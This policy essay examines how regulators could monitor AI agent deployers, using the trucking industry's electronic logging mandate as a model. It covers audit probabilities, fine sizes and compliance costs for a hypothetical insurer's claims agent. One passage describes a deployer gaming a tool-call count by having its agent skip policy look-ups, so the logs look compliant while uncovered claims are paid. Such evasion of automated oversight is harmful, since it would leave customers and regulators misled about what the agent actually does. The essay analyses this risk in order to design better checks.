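Ansari discusses research proposing that companies that rent out computing power act as record-keepers and verifiers for regulators. These companies often also serve the models that deployers use, but nobody has worked out how they would fill these roles in practice for everyday requests, which arrive in huge numbers and often come from other software. Monitoring requests in detail would also intrude on users' privacy. A deployer that runs an open-weight model itself has no provider whose checks it can rely on.

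The insurer could inherit the provider's checks of its model version. It could also inherit checks of its tools if the provider stored their approved definitions. If the provider also hosted the sandbox, the provider could test the firewall for all its customers. The insurer would still have to test its own payment service and handlers.

### What automatic records changed

The logging devices replaced paper logbooks, which drivers could falsify more easily. Scott, Balthrop and Miller studied the effect using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared smaller trucking companies, most of which had waited for the deadline, with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier.

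University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that companies with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the working-hours rules after the deadline for electronic logging devices. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36% at first, and by more than 50% once the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration enforced the rule strictly. Automatic records therefore seem to have worked better when inspectors acted on them.

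But the same one-truck companies had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding. The researchers suggest that drivers were hurrying to cover more miles within their strictly recorded hours. The government had predicted the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes a year, but crashes among small companies did not fall and may have risen.

AI deployers could respond to automatic checks in the same way. If the regulator counted only tool calls, the insurer's engineers might have the agent skip the policy look-up to save calls. The log would show fewer than 40 calls per claim while the agent paid claims that the policy didn't cover. Having a person read the quarterly sample of claims is expensive but can catch this.

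Marino and Lane argue that automated compliance is the only realistic option, because AI systems are too complex and change too quickly for people to keep checking by hand. They also expect it to lower costs, which would help small firms enter the market. They present a plan for such software but do not test it, and they admit that collecting all the necessary information would be a huge task. The trucking results support their case for using automation to detect conduct that a device measures, but also show that better compliance with one rule does not necessarily make the whole activity safer.

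### Random audits and the size of the penalty

As with concealed breaches, the penalty has to make up for the low chance of being caught. Suppose a deployer gains G from a breach, the regulator audits it with probability p, and an audit detects the breach with probability d. If the deployer cares only about its average profit, the smallest fine that removes the gain is:

F = G ÷ (p × d)

A firm might save €100,000 a year by letting its agent make decisions that a person should approve. If it faced a 2% chance of an audit that year, and an audit would detect this half the time, the fine would have to be €100,000 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5) = €10 million to offset the saving. A large company could pay that, but a firm with €500,000 in the bank would go bankrupt first, so a €10 million fine would deter it little more than a €500,000 one.

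The owner of a bankrupt firm may also start another. American trucking regulators have the same problem with "chameleon carriers", which use fraud and shell companies to stay in business. The Department of Transportation plans to shut down their networks and require every trucking company to have a physical office where inspectors can see its records within 48 hours. An AI regulator could ban the responsible managers as well as fine the firm.

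Suspension is often a better penalty for small firms because it doesn't depend on how much money they have. In May 2026, inspectors checked 54,575 trucks and buses across North America in three days and took 19% of them off the road until they were repaired, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations*. Inspectors don't choose vehicles purely at random, so the share for all vehicles may differ. Still, the result suggests serious faults remain common even under well-established roadside checks.

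The inspectors were looking especially for tampering with logging devices. Lockridge (2026) reports in *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* that companies the inspectors cited for tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than other companies. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which did the analysis, warns that this is only an association, so tampering may not cause the crashes. It is still a useful sign of which companies to inspect next. An AI regulator could likewise first inspect deployers with unexplained gaps in their logs.

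Some audits should remain random, partly because random audits measure how common breaches are. If the regulator audited 1,800 randomly chosen deployers and found breaches at 5% of them, it could be 95% confident that auditing all deployers would find breaches at between 4% and 6% of them. Targeted inspections can't provide that estimate because they start with the firms that look worst.

However, audits take a lot of staff. In December 2025 the FMCSA assigned more than 300 investigators to audit about 1,500 driver-training providers, or about five per investigator.

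### What the insurer would spend

The insurer's own work depends mainly on its test schedule, which sets the number of tests, sampled claims and planted requests. The times used for this work are assumptions.

| Task | Assumption | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sampled claims | 299 a quarter, 10 minutes each | 200 |
| Planted faulty requests | 240 a year, 20 minutes each to write and review | 80 |
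| Late and failed tests | 36 a year, 4 hours each | 144 |
| Maintaining the test software | 2 hours a week | 104 |
| Matching the log with the provider's bill | 10 hours a quarter | 40 |
| Reports and signed declarations | 20 hours a quarter | 80 |
| Configuration changes | 8 rewordings at 15 hours each, one new model at 120 hours | 240 |
| Unannounced checks | 4 visits, 8 staff hours each | 32 |
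| Total | | 920 |

The 920 hours are a little more than half of one employee's year. At €60 an hour they would cost €55,200, and 64 hours of an outside auditor's time at €150 an hour would add €9,600. The total of €64,800 comes to about 27 cents for each of the insurer's 240,000 claims a year. It leaves out the work of building the gateway and the log, which might take another 1,500 hours in the first year, and the time handlers spend approving real payments. If all the time estimates were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the insurer's staff would need either 460 or 1,840 hours.

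Very little of this work depends on the number of claims. A small competitor that settled 6,000 claims a year with the same kind of agent would need almost as many tests, sampled claims and reports as the insurer, so it would pay nearly €11 per claim, about 40 times as much.

### Estimates for the AI Act and the reliefs of 2026

Estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act vary widely. Marino and Lane cite a 2021 estimate by Laurer and colleagues that compliance could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and a 2024 estimate by Koh and colleagues of up to €400,000 for some types of system. The two figures would be equal only for a system costing about €2.4 million, so they probably assume different kinds of system or company.

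Both figures are upper limits, and Marino and Lane do not explain how either team reached its figure. The 2021 estimate predates the final Act, and neither estimate reflects the changes made in 2026. Marino and Lane also present the figures as costs to developers, so a deployer that buys a finished system would probably pay less.

A cost of 17% would be proportionate to what each firm spends on its system, whereas a fixed €400,000 would fall more heavily on small firms. It would be 20% of a year's turnover for a firm with sales of €2 million, but 0.02% for one with sales of €2 billion.

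The 2026 amendments reduced some of the burden. According to the European Union's recitals, the delays that led to the postponement had also made compliance more burdensome than expected. Part of the burden therefore came from how governments introduced the rules.

The amendments also extended several reliefs for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. These firms can now use simplified technical documentation, and the private bodies that assess high-risk products must accept it, according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). ACT is an industry association that lobbied for such changes. The Commission's original proposal, available on IPEX, also called for authorities to give small mid-caps special consideration when setting penalties.

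The insurer is probably too large to benefit. If its average claim were €1,000, it would pay out €240 million a year, so its turnover would almost certainly exceed €150 million. The high-risk rules probably do not cover its agent anyway.

### Whether to exempt small deployers

Small firms have a good argument that fixed costs favour their larger competitors. In testimony to the US House small business committee, Wiederhold (2017) said the trucking rule would cost an estimated $1.8 billion a year and bring small truckers no safety or economic benefit. Later crash figures partly support that view. High fixed costs can also push small firms out of the market, leaving customers with fewer insurers.

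The argument against exempting small firms is that it would leave most deployers unchecked. According to the European Union's recitals, most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and most of those are at the smaller end. A large company could also avoid checks by moving a risky agent to a small subsidiary.

In trucking, exempting small companies would also have removed the check where violations were most common. Smaller companies broke the working-hours rules less often after electronic logging devices became compulsory, but still more often than the large companies in the comparison group. A small-business group asked the FMCSA to exempt companies with fewer than 50 employees from the requirement, arguing that their drivers would still have to obey the limits and keep paper records. FMCSA (2020) refused the request for the second time.

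A regulator can keep the same limits for everyone and reduce the work small firms must do to prove they comply. For example, a small insurer could buy a ready-made claims agent whose supplier has fixed the tools, hosts and call budget. The supplier would test these settings once for all its customers, and the regulator would inspect the supplier. The insurer's main remaining tasks would be reading sampled claims and planting faulty requests, which take 280 of the 920 hours.

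Ten small insurers with the same agent could also share the sample of 299 claims, so that each read about 30 a quarter. The combined sample would reveal a fault affecting 1% of claims across the group, but it could easily miss one that affected only a single insurer. Each insurer would still have to test its own handlers, because handlers at one insurer may read what they approve while those at another don't.
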